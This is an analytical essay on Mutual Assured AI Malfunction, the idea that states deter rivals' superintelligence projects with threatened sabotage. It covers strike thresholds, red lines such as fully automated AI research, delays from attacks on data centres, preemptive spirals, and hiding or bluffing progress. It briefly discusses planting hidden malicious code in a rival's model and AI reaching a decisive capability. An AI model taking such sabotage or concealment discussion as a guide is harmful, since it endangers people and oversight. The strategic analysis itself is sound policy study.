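A period is the time the government needs to learn the truth and act on it. If the risk of crossing is constant, 26% per period means that a racing rival needs a little over three more periods on average. A government that takes three months to investigate and strike should therefore wait if it expects the rival to need more than about ten months. If a takeoff lasts three weeks on average, the government would have to be able to investigate and strike within about six days for waiting to be the better choice. A government that expects a fast takeoff may feel it has to decide before the takeoff begins, when the evidence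 is weakest.

An unsure government may be unwilling to wait even if it thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely. Suppose a racing rival would certainly cross the threshold within the period if takeoff is fast, and would have a 5% chance of doing so if takeoff is slow. The government should then strike if it puts the chance of a fast takeoff above about 22%, so it should strike even if it thinks a slow takeoff is three times as likely as a fast one.

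### What the delay is used for

It is optimistic to assume that the state would be certain after one period. METR's estimates still ranged widely after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and a foreign intelligence service would have much worse access.

If the government learns nothing by waiting, it will face the same choice later, after running a risk in the meantime. Waiting and then striking brings a loss of 10 + 27*x*, which is never less than the loss from striking now. The only benefit of waiting is postponing the loss from the strike.

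A second look through the same imperfect warning system is somewhat better. Suppose it again catches 80% of racers and wrongly flags 10% of non-racers, and the government strikes only if the alarm sounds again. The expected loss from waiting is then 9.1 + 21.6*x*, so waiting is worthwhile only if *x* is below about 4%, compared with 26% when the government is sure to learn the truth. Poor intelligence can therefore make a government unwilling to wait even when its rival is progressing slowly.

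The rival can also use the delay to protect its project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that a state might try to bury its data centres deep underground to shield them from missiles. Suppose that a strike today would certainly work, but a strike one period later would fail with probability *y*. Even if the rival has no chance of crossing the threshold in the meantime, the expected loss from waiting is 3 + 30*y*, so the government should strike now if *y* is above about 23%. Digging is slow and fairly easy to see. Copying the model to several other sites would be much faster, and could make a later strike less useful before anyone noticed.

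Small steps that a government can stop or reverse, such as the covert cyberattacks low on MAIM's escalation ladder, make waiting more attractive. Suppose hackers can quietly degrade a training run at a loss of 1 to the government, halving the chance that a racing rival crosses the threshold in the next period. Sabotaging and then waiting has an expected loss of 4 + 13.5*x*, which is lower than for waiting alone if *x* is above about 7%, and lower than for a full strike if *x* is below about 44%.

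That is a wide range, and it supports the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that missile attacks would probably be unnecessary. But the calculation leaves out two problems. If the rival discovers the hackers, it may close the route the watching state was using to learn about the project. And if the finished model turns out to be weak after sabotage, analysts may be unable to tell whether the hackers succeeded or the rival was never close.

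### Watching a rival get closer

The chance of a breakthrough usually rises as a project matures, so a state that waits has to keep reconsidering whether to strike. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models this problem for new weapons in general. One state already has the weapon, and its rival may acquire it in any period with probability *λ*. The two bargain over a stake such as territory, and the state that would do better in a war gets the better deal. The first state therefore has to give up more once its rival has the weapon.

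Let *p* be the first state's present chance of winning a war and *d* the amount by which that chance would fall if the rival got the weapon. A war costs the first state *c* and both states together *C*, measured as shares of the stake in every period. A payoff one period later is worth *δ* times as much as the same payoff now. The first state attacks if

*λ* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × (*d* − *C*) > 1 − *p* + *c*

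The left side is the future loss the state expects from the rival's success, minus the costs of war that peace would avoid. The right side is what the state gives up by fighting now instead of demanding the whole stake while the rival is still weak.

For example, suppose that the rival's success would reduce the first state's chance of victory from 90% to 50%, that each side loses 5% of the stake if they go to war, and that next year counts for 90% as much as this year. The first state should attack once the rival's yearly chance of success is above 5.6%. If the first state's chance of victory would fall by less than ten percentage points, it should never attack, however close the rival is to success, because the losses from war would exceed what it could save.

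Because *λ* starts low and rises, a state may sensibly put off a war until the rival is close to success, but it risks waiting too long if the rival is lucky. Bas and Coe suggest that this is partly why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. American intelligence thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb by 1953, but they first tested one in 1949. The losses expected from a war could also explain the restraint, and Bas and Coe admit they cannot tell from their model which explanation is right.

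In their account, secrecy can also make an attack less likely. A government with a perfect view of the programme could wait until just before it succeeded, when the reason to attack would be strongest. A government that could see nothing would have to guess the date of success from the difficulty of the technology. Its guesses would be spread over many years, so the chance of success in any one year might never look high enough to justify a war.

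This seems to contradict the finding that poor intelligence leads to more strikes, but the two results assume that the watching state is unsure about different things. In Debs and Monteiro's model, it doesn't know whether its rival is arming at all, while in Bas and Coe's, it knows the rival is trying but not how far it has got. Both kinds of uncertainty apply to AI. American and Chinese companies openly try to build more capable systems, but a government may not know whether a rival has started fully automated research.

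Bas and Coe also consider the period before either state has the new technology, which more closely matches the race between the United States and China. If the two states' prospects are exactly balanced, neither expects power to shift against it, so neither attacks. A state is more likely to attack when it expects to fall behind, or when it fears that a war will follow once one side has the technology. Uncertainty about what the technology will do makes war less likely, because most inventions have only a modest effect on the balance of power.

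That is reassuring for a close race, but less so if leaders believe the next invention may be decisive. In the model, a chance of winning the whole stake offsets an equal chance of losing it. But a government that fears domination more than it wants supremacy may find an even race frightening.

### When silence becomes suspicious

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* models a rival's programme that must complete an early stage and then a late one. The watching state sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached, but often learns nothing. If it would attack a programme known to be in the late stage, it may also attack after long enough without news, because its suspicion that the programme has reached that stage grows each time no report arrives.

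Let *a* be the yearly chance of completing the early stage and *b* the yearly chance of completing the late one. After *n* years without news,

chance that the rival is in the late stage = *aS* / (1 + *aS*)

where *S* = *r* + *r*² + … + *rⁿ* and *r* = (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*).

If the early stage is fairly easy (*a* = 30%) and the late one hard (*b* = 10%), suspicion reaches 28% after one year, 60% after three and 94% after ten. If the early stage is the hard one (*a* = 10%, *b* = 30%), suspicion never rises above 26%. A rival that got past a hard early stage would probably finish soon afterwards, and everyone would know, so a rival that hasn't finished is probably still in the early stage.

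For AI, the early stage could be automating research and the late stage getting from there to a decisive capability. In a slow takeoff, the late stage would be hard. The watching state would have more time to investigate, but the longer it went without news, the more convinced it would become that the rival had already automated its research, and it might attack a rival that had not. In a fast takeoff, a lack of news would remain fairly reassuring, and the watching state would be more likely to overlook a real danger than to act on a false one.

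This reassurance assumes that everybody learns immediately when a programme succeeds, which is more realistic for nuclear weapons than for AI. A nuclear test is hard to hide, but a state with a decisive AI capability might keep it secret until it was ready to use it, so its rivals could not be sure that silence meant failure.

A single reliable report that the programme is still in the early stage reduces suspicion to zero, but suspicion then starts to build again. Crises can therefore start and end without any change in the rival's intentions. Whether a crisis ends in war may depend on whether such a report arrives in time.

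The historical record on nuclear programmes fits the idea that governments wait to attack until success looks close. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises Bas and Coe's data on 219 peacetime cases. States attacked in about 6% of cases when they thought a programme was less than four years from success, and in 1.9% when they thought it was further away. They were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when they thought success was near. The estimates may not have caused the attacks, since a government that already wants a war may welcome an alarming estimate.

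A government about to strike may also be well placed to negotiate. In their later work on deals, Bas and Coe find that states can agree to stop a nuclear programme only if the alternative is a damaging conflict. The watching state can enforce a deal made late in the programme by threatening an immediate attack, but it has to rely on sanctions to enforce an early one.

### Why leaders might hold back

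In the same data, governments that thought a rival was less than four years from a bomb still did not attack in about 94% of cases. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a war over AGI is unlikely.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to expect states to hold back from attacking a rival's AI programme. Leaders have neither experience nor concrete evidence of superintelligence, so they are likely to dismiss it as "science fiction". Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity".

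In the example's terms, such leaders put the chance of danger well below 10%, or the harm from a strike well above 10. They may also expect more blame for starting a needless war than for waiting another month. Deep uncertainty would then paralyze the watching state, making it more likely to miss a warning than to act on a false alarm. Rendall and colleagues do not find this entirely reassuring, because complacent leaders may also underestimate the risk of losing control of their own AI.

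Data centres appear harmless, but this may protect them less than one would expect. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, and many of the targeted programmes were officially peaceful and under international safeguards.

Leaders may also stop thinking of superintelligence as fiction. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", in which he treats AI as worth racing for, though not yet as a threat worth going to war over. They accept that a state might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself explosively. If the evidence stays ambiguous, the restraint they describe may last longer, possibly until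 it is too late to strike.

A government's past restraint does not show what would make it strike. It may have held back because it thinks a war would do it too much harm or because it thinks the danger is remote. It may also be waiting for better evidence, in which case a single new report could lead it to strike.

### Is expected value a fair model of the decision?

Expected-value reasoning requires numbers that nobody can measure. Suppose advisers could defend any estimate from 10 to 60 for the losses from a strike, and any from 30 to 1,000 for the losses from an unstopped race. The standard of proof for a strike could then be as low as 1%, or so high that even certainty would not justify one, so two advisers could use the same method correctly and give opposite advice.

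Tan cites economists who argue that ordinary expected-utility calculations fail under deep uncertainty about a catastrophe, and that strong precaution is then justified. This advice is useful when only one option could lead to disaster. But a government deciding whether to strike risks domination if it waits and nuclear war if it attacks, so it is unclear which choice counts as precaution.

An unsure state could ignore probabilities and choose the option it would regret least in the worst case. Unlike an expected-value calculation, this rule takes no account of evidence. With the original numbers, a government loses 10 more than necessary if it strikes an innocent rival and 90 more than necessary if it fails to strike a racing one, so by this rule it should strike without any evidence. But if a strike could start a war in which it would lose 1,000, then by the same rule it should not strike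 even when the evidence is excellent.

A more practical objection is that a government does not have a single set of beliefs. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders think about uncertainty differently. If the analysts put the chance of racing at 5% and the planners put it at 40%, a president who accepts the 10% standard still has to decide whom to believe. The average, about 23%, favours a strike, although half the advisers think the evidence is too weak for one.

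## Is the threat believable without a clear line?

If a government's own advisers cannot agree on when to strike, its rival will find it even harder to guess. To be deterred, the rival needs some idea of what would provoke an attack, and it must believe that the government could carry one out and would dare to.

In an April 2025 essay for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

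1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes it is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes it is willing to.
6. The threatened response would cost the rival more than it hopes to gain.
7. The rival's leaders pay attention to costs and benefits.

Abecassis's example is the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States does not say exactly how it would respond, but China cannot invade Taiwan without launching an attack that everyone would see. Abecassis thinks MAIM has no comparable line, and he considers this its main weakness. He also has doubts about most of the other conditions.

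### Steps too small to fight over

Salami slicing means taking something in steps so small that none of them seems worth a war. Delaney describes how the United States might do this with AI, by slowly adding computing capacity and enlarging its training runs so that China never sees a jump big enough to act on. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask what level of development China would call too much. If AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, as Abecassis expects, the United States would avoid sudden jumps without planning to.

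Suppose, as before, that the watching state would lose 10 by striking and 100 if a rival gained a decisive capability. The rival takes 20 steps, and each adds one percentage point to its chance of gaining that capability. A single step adds an expected loss of only 1, which does not justify a strike, but all 20 together add 20, twice the loss from striking. A government that judges each step separately will never act, even though the total expected loss exceeds 10 from the eleventh step on.

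A competent government could avoid this mistake by keeping a running total, but it would still have trouble explaining why it acted at the eleventh step, which looks just like the tenth. The developing state could not have known that it should stop there, and the watching state's allies would ask what had changed.

### Could fully automated research be the line?

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research, as distinct from today's AI-assisted work, is a usable red line. They write that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs were engineering the next generation of AI by themselves.

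The distinction is clear at the extremes but not in between. A company might keep a few employees to approve whatever its AI systems propose, and claim that people were still making the decisions. A threshold based on how much AI speeds up research would be harder to evade, but it can still be disputed. Anthropic has tried to set such thresholds, and METR's staff disagreed with the company about whether its models had crossed one. A foreign government would have far less information than either Anthropic or METR.

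Moving the line back from automating research to having an AI that could do it does not help. Abecassis points out that the best models improve at many things together. A model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, so building the next good programming assistant would cross the line.

In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks says that fully automated research "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". Spies might well hear of a decision to let AI systems work unsupervised, but satellite images would not show it.

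The watching state also has to find out early enough to act. Abecassis objects that a line at automated research is about as late as anyone could choose, leaving very little distance between permitted work and a decisive capability. In the earlier example, spies have an 80% chance of discovering a secret project within a year. If the watching state needs three months to prepare a strike, it must discover a six-month project in the first three months to stop it, and it has a 33% chance of doing so. The chance of discovering the project in time is 70% if it lasts one year and 94% if it lasts two.

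In the detection example, the threat deterred only if the chance of detection was above about 63%. With these numbers, the forbidden work would have to take at least ten and a half months for the chance to be that high. Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that getting from automated research to superintelligence would take "months to years". Their red line could therefore work if it took years but fail if it took only a few months.

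### Earlier lines are easier to see

Abecassis would rather draw the line at making advanced chips, or at concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. A state can see both much more easily than it can see research. The largest sites take almost two years to build, so the watching state would also have plenty of time to respond.

Most of what such a line forbids is harmless. Large data centres train new models, but they also run ordinary software and chatbots, and a ban on these centres would affect all of these uses. Abecassis accepts that his proposal would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. He says openly that it is meant to prevent advanced AI altogether, whereas MAIM's supporters want to steer development away from the most dangerous methods.

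Both countries may also have crossed such a line already. A threat would then have to make them close existing data centres, which is usually harder than deterring them from building new ones. Governments could set the limit just above the largest existing site, but they would have to hope that existing sites were too small for automated research.

A fixed limit on hardware would also become less useful as software improved. A reader commenting on Delaney's original post assumes that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit by two-thirds every year, and they would soon be policing projects that thousands of companies could afford.

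An early line is easier to monitor, but states would be less willing to enforce it. Leaders would find it hard to justify bombing a data center for its size alone, especially when their own country has several like it. Hendrycks and Khoja, who are open to an earlier line, think states need transparency and verification before they can enforce finer restrictions.

### Threatening a rival to make it open up

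Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that MAIM would help produce that transparency, because the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not depend on espionage alone. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack over violations it cannot see, and it cannot see them until the threat has secured inspections.

He suggests that the watching state could instead threaten ordinary AI projects, or even targets unrelated to AI, unless its rival opened up to inspection. It would then be responding to a refusal, which is easy to see. Abecassis says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist the blackmail. A state that gave in might also show inspectors only what it wanted them to see. And some of the states that refused would be innocent, like the governments in Jelnov and colleagues' model that would rather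 suffer an attack than lose face.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with what states can do on their own and develop into international verification. If so, the argument is less circular than it looks, because the watching state already has some knowledge from spying. Moderate intelligence would support a moderately credible threat, which might persuade the rival to be a little more transparent and so make the next threat more credible. This is plausible, but the danger is greatest at the beginning, when intelligence is worst.

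### Can a vague threat deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid. Laws are similarly imprecise when they require people to behave "reasonably". Tax law is one of the few areas of law that avoids such words, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider it particularly fragile.

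Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. It is unclear exactly what a jet or drone would have to do before somebody shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would ever shoot.

A small example with invented numbers shows why this can work. The developing state can take ten steps, each worth 1.5 to it. The watching state will attack at one of them, ending the project and costing the developing state 10. The developing state does not know which step will provoke the attack and thinks all ten are equally likely. It should take another step only if the chance of provoking an attack is below 15%.

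The chance of crossing the line is one in ten at the first step, and it rises after every step that brings no attack, because fewer steps remain where the line could be. At the fifth step it reaches one in six, which is more risk than the developing state will accept, so it stops after four. If it had known that the line was at the eighth step, it would have taken seven. A vague threat can therefore deter more than a precise one.

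But the example assumes that the watching state sees every step. Suppose it has only a 50% chance of noticing the step that would make it attack, and never learns of that step later if it misses it. The risk of attack at each step then starts at 5% and never rises above about 9%, so the developing state takes all ten steps. The developing state stops early only if the chance of noticing is at least 64%, and at 64% it gives up only the last step. In reality, the last steps would also be worth far more than the first, which would make stopping even less attractive.

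The comparison with power grids and aircraft is therefore weaker than it looks. In those cases, the facts are fairly clear and only the response is uncertain. Engineers know when a grid has failed, radar shows where a jet has flown, and a court hears evidence before it decides what was reasonable. With AI, the watching state may not know whether its rival has done anything, and the rival may not know how close it is to a decisive capability. Uncertainty about the response may deter the rival, but it has less reason to hold back if it doubts that its progress can be detected. If it cannot measure its own progress, it may also cross the threshold for attack by accident.

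Iran made a threat with a much clearer trigger in April 2026. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a video threatening to attack OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. Both sides would have known whether the bombing had happened.

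Hendrycks and Khoja recommend ongoing talks to make vague threats more precise, and they agree that a threshold as poorly defined as "AGI" would be of little use. Talks can help each side understand what the other fears, but they are less useful for establishing what is happening in a laboratory unless the two sides also exchange evidence.

If talks fail, early, low-level attacks are supposed to show where the line is, and Delaney thinks they would leave time to negotiate. But the developing state could not tell from a disrupted training run which of its many activities had prompted the attack. And if the attack followed a false alarm, a state that had kept within the limits might conclude that it gains nothing by doing so.

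### Would strikes stop a project or only delay it?

Even a clear line would not deter if the watching state could not carry out the attack it threatened. Mazarr, repeating a doubt he first raised with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

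An attacker might not have to hit hundreds of sites as long as the most advanced work depends on a few very large ones, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider vulnerable.

Abecassis expects all the main methods of attack to cause delay rather than failure. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good copy. Malicious software can destroy equipment, but Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread among different organisations and types of hardware, and their operators could limit the damage by switching off the power. It would also be hard to reach enough targets with missiles and drones.

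If progress is proportional to the number of working chips, and the project does not finish before replacements arrive,

delay = share of chips destroyed × time needed to replace them

An attack that destroyed half the chips for a year would cause a six-month delay, which is Delaney's minimum for an effective attack. One that destroyed 11% would cause a delay of less than six weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Blocking supply would increase the replacement time in the formula, and it may be a better use of effort than trying to hit every building.

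Iran's attacks on Amazon give some evidence of how much damage a cheap weapon can do. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Kahn (2026) reports that the attacks forced the sites offline and interrupted banking and payments.

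Six months after the strikes, Amazon said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). But Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that customers shifted their work to other regions. Amazon also had the money to build elsewhere, since it had committed $220 billion to infrastructure that year (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

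A frontier AI project would be harder to move than a bank's payment system because few places have enough suitable idle chips, but its owner could still reassign chips from less urgent work. The attacker would also have to choose the right building. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces were using the sites it hit, and cloud companies can shift work between sites without telling anyone.

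Delaney suggests some ways to do more lasting harm. China might insert hidden malicious code into an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then be afraid to trust the model with military work. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could damage electronics and power grids over a wide area and set AI development back by years, but the United States might find it hard to believe that China would use a nuclear weapon to do this.

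### Is a delay enough?

Abecassis doubts that the prospect of a delay would deter a government that hoped for permanent security or feared domination. To deter such a government, the watching state would probably have to threaten targets beyond AI, which would turn denial into punishment and make escalation more likely. He also thinks neither the United States nor China would be content with second place.

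Abecassis does see one reason why MAIM might work better than a simple calculation suggests. Leaders are often averse to risk, and they might give up a project that was likely to end in sabotage even if its average outcome was good. But they might also be afraid that restraining private companies would lose them the race. He does not claim to know whether uncertainty about AI would make leaders cautious or reckless.

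The threat of delay is also stronger when the rivals are close, as the United States and China seem to be. An attack that set the leader back six months could wipe out a six-month lead but would leave most of a two-year lead intact. In a close race, however, the watching state also has less reason to attack.

### Would a government dare?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that threats of retaliation could deter the sabotage itself. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider that before attacking an American data centre, even if it used no missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague threats work. If they are right that it protects the power grid, it may well protect data centres too, which would make China's threat to attack them less believable.

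Quiet sabotage would probably not provoke nuclear retaliation. A commenter on Delaney's post thinks the United States would most likely respond with cyberattacks of its own, which would give its hawks a way to retaliate short of war. So a threat of mild sabotage is fairly credible. But mild sabotage also causes the shortest delays, and a government would be most afraid to order the attacks that would do more damage.

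Delaney notes that China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. An American president might have to decide how to respond before the warheads landed, and Chinese leaders know this.

Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once officials understand what superintelligence would mean. They compare it to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is possible, but the change would have to come before the crisis. Delaney thinks attacks on data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. He also warns that China has a history of issuing "final warnings" without acting on them, so the United States might mistake a real threat for a bluff.

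### What Delaney's 25% means

Delaney quantified these doubts in December 2025, estimating a 70% chance that China would fear disempowerment, a 60% chance that it would then attack effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three, about 25%, is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. It would be 39% if each estimate were ten percentage points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower.

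Delaney treats the three claims as largely independent, but he does not need to, because each of his later estimates already assumes that the earlier claims are true. Independence would matter only if he had estimated each claim separately. In that case, the same three numbers could give a combined chance of up to 60% if the claims tended to be true or false together.

Readers of Delaney's post disagreed with him in both directions. For low-level sabotage, one reader put the three claims at 90%, 95% and 70%, which multiply to about 60%. The same reader thought China was only about 20% likely to use extreme measures, which lowers the product to about 13%. Another reader thought Delaney's 70% for the first claim was too high, because elderly party leaders would find superintelligence outlandish and Chinese technology executives would keep assuring them that China was close behind.

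These figures do not quite measure deterrence, because Delaney counts his second claim as true only if attacks actually delay American development. The 25% therefore leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the United States takes the threat seriously and never starts. An American president who accepted his first two estimates would expect a 42% chance of losing at least six months. That might discourage a president with a short lead, but one who expected to win within the year could easily take the risk.

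## Does fear of attack lead states to hide, rush or strike first?

A state whose AI project is threatened with sabotage could give it up, but it could also hide the work, mislead its rival about its progress, rush to finish before an attack comes, or attack first.

### Schelling's burglar

Nuclear strategists have long worried that fear of attack could lead a state to strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two states that both want peace might go to war because each fears the other will attack out of fear. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). The chapter opens with a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he expects the man to shoot, the man may shoot because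 he expects this, and so on.

It looks as if a small suspicion on each side could grow into near certainty this way. Schelling tested the idea with a simple game:

- Peace is worth 1 to each side.
- A state that surprises its rival gets 0.5, and the rival gets −0.5.
- If both attack at once, each gets 0.

Peace is better than even a successful surprise attack, so neither side has a reason to start a war. Schelling then supposes that there is a known chance *P* that the rival will attack anyway, by mistake or because it is irrational. Holding back is still better if

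*P* / (1 − *P*) < loss from attacking needlessly / loss from failing to attack when the rival does

Both losses are 0.5 here, so fear justifies an attack only if *P* is above 50%. If *P* is 20% for each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4. Both sides can calculate this, and each knows that the other can, so fear of the other's fear gives neither side a further reason to attack. If *P* is above 50% for even one side, both attack at once.

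Suspicion does grow if fear itself makes people more likely to attack. The man's fright makes him more likely to shoot, the burglar sees this and gets more frightened, and the man notices that too. Schelling found that fallible warning systems have the same effect on calm governments. A radar crew can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will act on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival starts acting on weaker evidence too. In Schelling's symmetrical case, both sides would be safer if they agreed to have no warning systems.

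### Arnold's version for AI

In his essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold describes a "preemptive spiral" between two states racing to superintelligence. One state's leaders reason that their rival will attack if it thinks they are close to superintelligence, and that they will lose if they are attacked, so they must attack first. The rival can reason the same way, which puts it under pressure to act even sooner.

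The first step is doubtful, because governments have rarely attacked a rival's nuclear programme even when a bomb seemed close, and Delaney is far from certain that China would attack an American AI project. A state that thinks it is close to success might reasonably fear an attack but shouldn't assume one is coming.

The second step depends on what the state would lose. Sabotage would probably set the state back by some months, which is a serious loss in a close race but not a defeat, because it would still have its army, nuclear weapons and researchers.

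The last step is the weakest, because destroying a rival's data centres does not destroy its missiles or cyber forces. In Schelling's game, a state that attacks at the same time as its rival is 0.5 better off than one taken by surprise. If attacking data centres made a state only 0.1 better off when its rival was going to attack, and a needless attack still made it 0.5 worse off, fear alone would justify attacking only if the chance of an enemy attack were above 83%. The victim could also hit back, which would increase the attacker's loss from a needless attack. If that loss were 1 instead of 0.5, the chance would have to be above 91%.

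To protect its data centres, a state would have to destroy the forces that threaten them. Against a nuclear power, this means attempting a disarming strike, which Fearon thinks nobody could rely on. Arnold rightly adds that the pressure to attack is greatest when the rival also seems close to superintelligence. But that added pressure is the ordinary motive for preventive war, which a state can have without fearing an attack.

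### When striking first would protect a state

Arnold's argument would be much stronger if the AI were the means of attack. If a rival's cyberattack would come from thousands of AI hackers running in a few large data centres, bombing those data centres would disarm the rival, much as bombing its missile silos would. Each side's weapons would then be vulnerable to the other, and striking first would bring a large advantage. Copies of the AI running elsewhere would reduce that advantage.

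Striking first could also help a state that would lose its means of sabotage by waiting. Hackers with a hidden route into a rival's data centre may lose it as soon as a conflict starts, because the rival will disconnect its networks and search for intruders, so they would have to use it early. The quiet sabotage that MAIM's supporters prefer may therefore tempt states to strike first more than missiles do, although an attack made by mistake would do less harm.

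A third case is a race in which only the relative lead matters, as Delaney thinks it does. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power and can destroy half of the other's. If one state attacks and the other does nothing, the victim has 50 units against 100. If the victim retaliates, both have 50. Both would also have 50 if the victim had struck first and the other side had retaliated, so a state that cares about its relative position has a reason to retaliate rather than to pre-empt. The order matters only if the attacker could reach a decisive capability before the victim retaliated, or if the attack also damaged the victim's means of retaliating.

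Frightened leaders may not make these distinctions. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments could disagree about which is stronger and both go to war expecting to win. One of them might already have suffered a cyberattack without knowing it. Rendall and colleagues also think that fear of a disarming strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis" even if the fear was unjustified. An attack made out of fear, like that of Schelling's nervous burglar, is a more realistic danger than a calculated one.

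### Hiding makes innocent states look guilty

For the state developing AI, hiding is much safer than attacking. Arnold expects both sides to use extreme secrecy and intensive counterespionage, as the superpowers did in the Cold War. They could also spread their AI work over many sites or run it in buildings that serve the public.

All of this lowers the detection probability. In the earlier detection example, the developing state itself did worse when its rival could not observe it well enough to deter it. The developing state would gain from being unable to hide, but as long as it can hide, its rival has to allow for the possibility that it is hiding.

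An innocent state may hide its work too. It may want to keep its models from thieves, terrorists or commercial competitors. How guilty this makes it look depends on how common such caution is. Suppose that 5% of rivals are racing and that all of them are secretive. The chance that a secretive state is racing would then be:

| Share of innocent states that are secretive | Chance that a secretive state is racing |
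|---|---|
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

If most innocent states are open about their AI work, a secretive one risks being suspected and attacked. The threat of attack gives innocent states another reason for secrecy, and as more of them hide their work, secrecy becomes weaker evidence of guilt. That protects innocent states from suspicion but makes guilty ones harder for the watching state to identify.

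Hendrycks and Khoja would take it as "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions if a state protected its project against sabotage, refused to be transparent and carried on after milder attacks. That seems too strong, because a state that had done nothing forbidden would also protect its data centres after sabotage, and it might well refuse to let the suspected saboteur inspect them.

Critics of MAIM have a similar difficulty. Mazarr wants the United States to conceal and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure so that no rival could cripple it in one attack. He also wants the United States to have the "maximum possible knowledge" of Chinese AI, which would be much harder to get if China concealed and dispersed its own infrastructure.

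### Bluffing in both directions

A state can hide its progress by misleading its rival as well as by keeping silent. Arnold imagines China releasing false information, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, to look less advanced than it is. He considers this rational because China would want to avoid sabotage and win the race, but he thinks it would destabilise MAIM, especially if the United States discovered the deception.

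A state that is far behind will say so, but a state about to win has every reason to say the same, so a sensible rival will give the statement little weight. False evidence, such as planted messages or a deliberately poor test score, might work better. But if the rival discovers one fake, it will also doubt genuine evidence of weakness, and the state could later be unable to prove that it really is behind.

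A state might instead exaggerate, claiming that it already has a decisive capability, so a strike would come too late and provoke terrible retaliation. Suppose the watching state is sure that its rival is racing but unsure whether it already has that capability. As before, the watching state loses 10 if it strikes and 100 if the race is not stopped. If a late strike would merely fail, the watching state should attack unless it is at least 90% sure that it is too late. If a late strike would also provoke retaliation that inflicted a further loss of 100, that threshold falls to 45%.

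Exaggerating progress is therefore dangerous, because a rival that only partly believes the claim may conclude that the project is nearly finished and that it has to act now. Saddam Hussein's ambiguity about his weapons was a less extreme bluff, and it did not prevent the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A state could make its claim more convincing with a demonstration, such as breaking into a well-defended network, but if it lacked a decisive capability, the demonstration would give its rival a strong reason to attack.

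### Finishing before the attack

The state developing superintelligence might escape the threat of attack altogether by rushing. Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival can attack could prevent the attack that MAIM threatens. This assumes that a new superintelligence could protect the state almost immediately. It might be able to defend its data centres from hackers fairly soon. Stopping a nuclear power's missiles would be much harder, for the reasons Fearon gives, so a state that won the race would still have reason to fear an attack.

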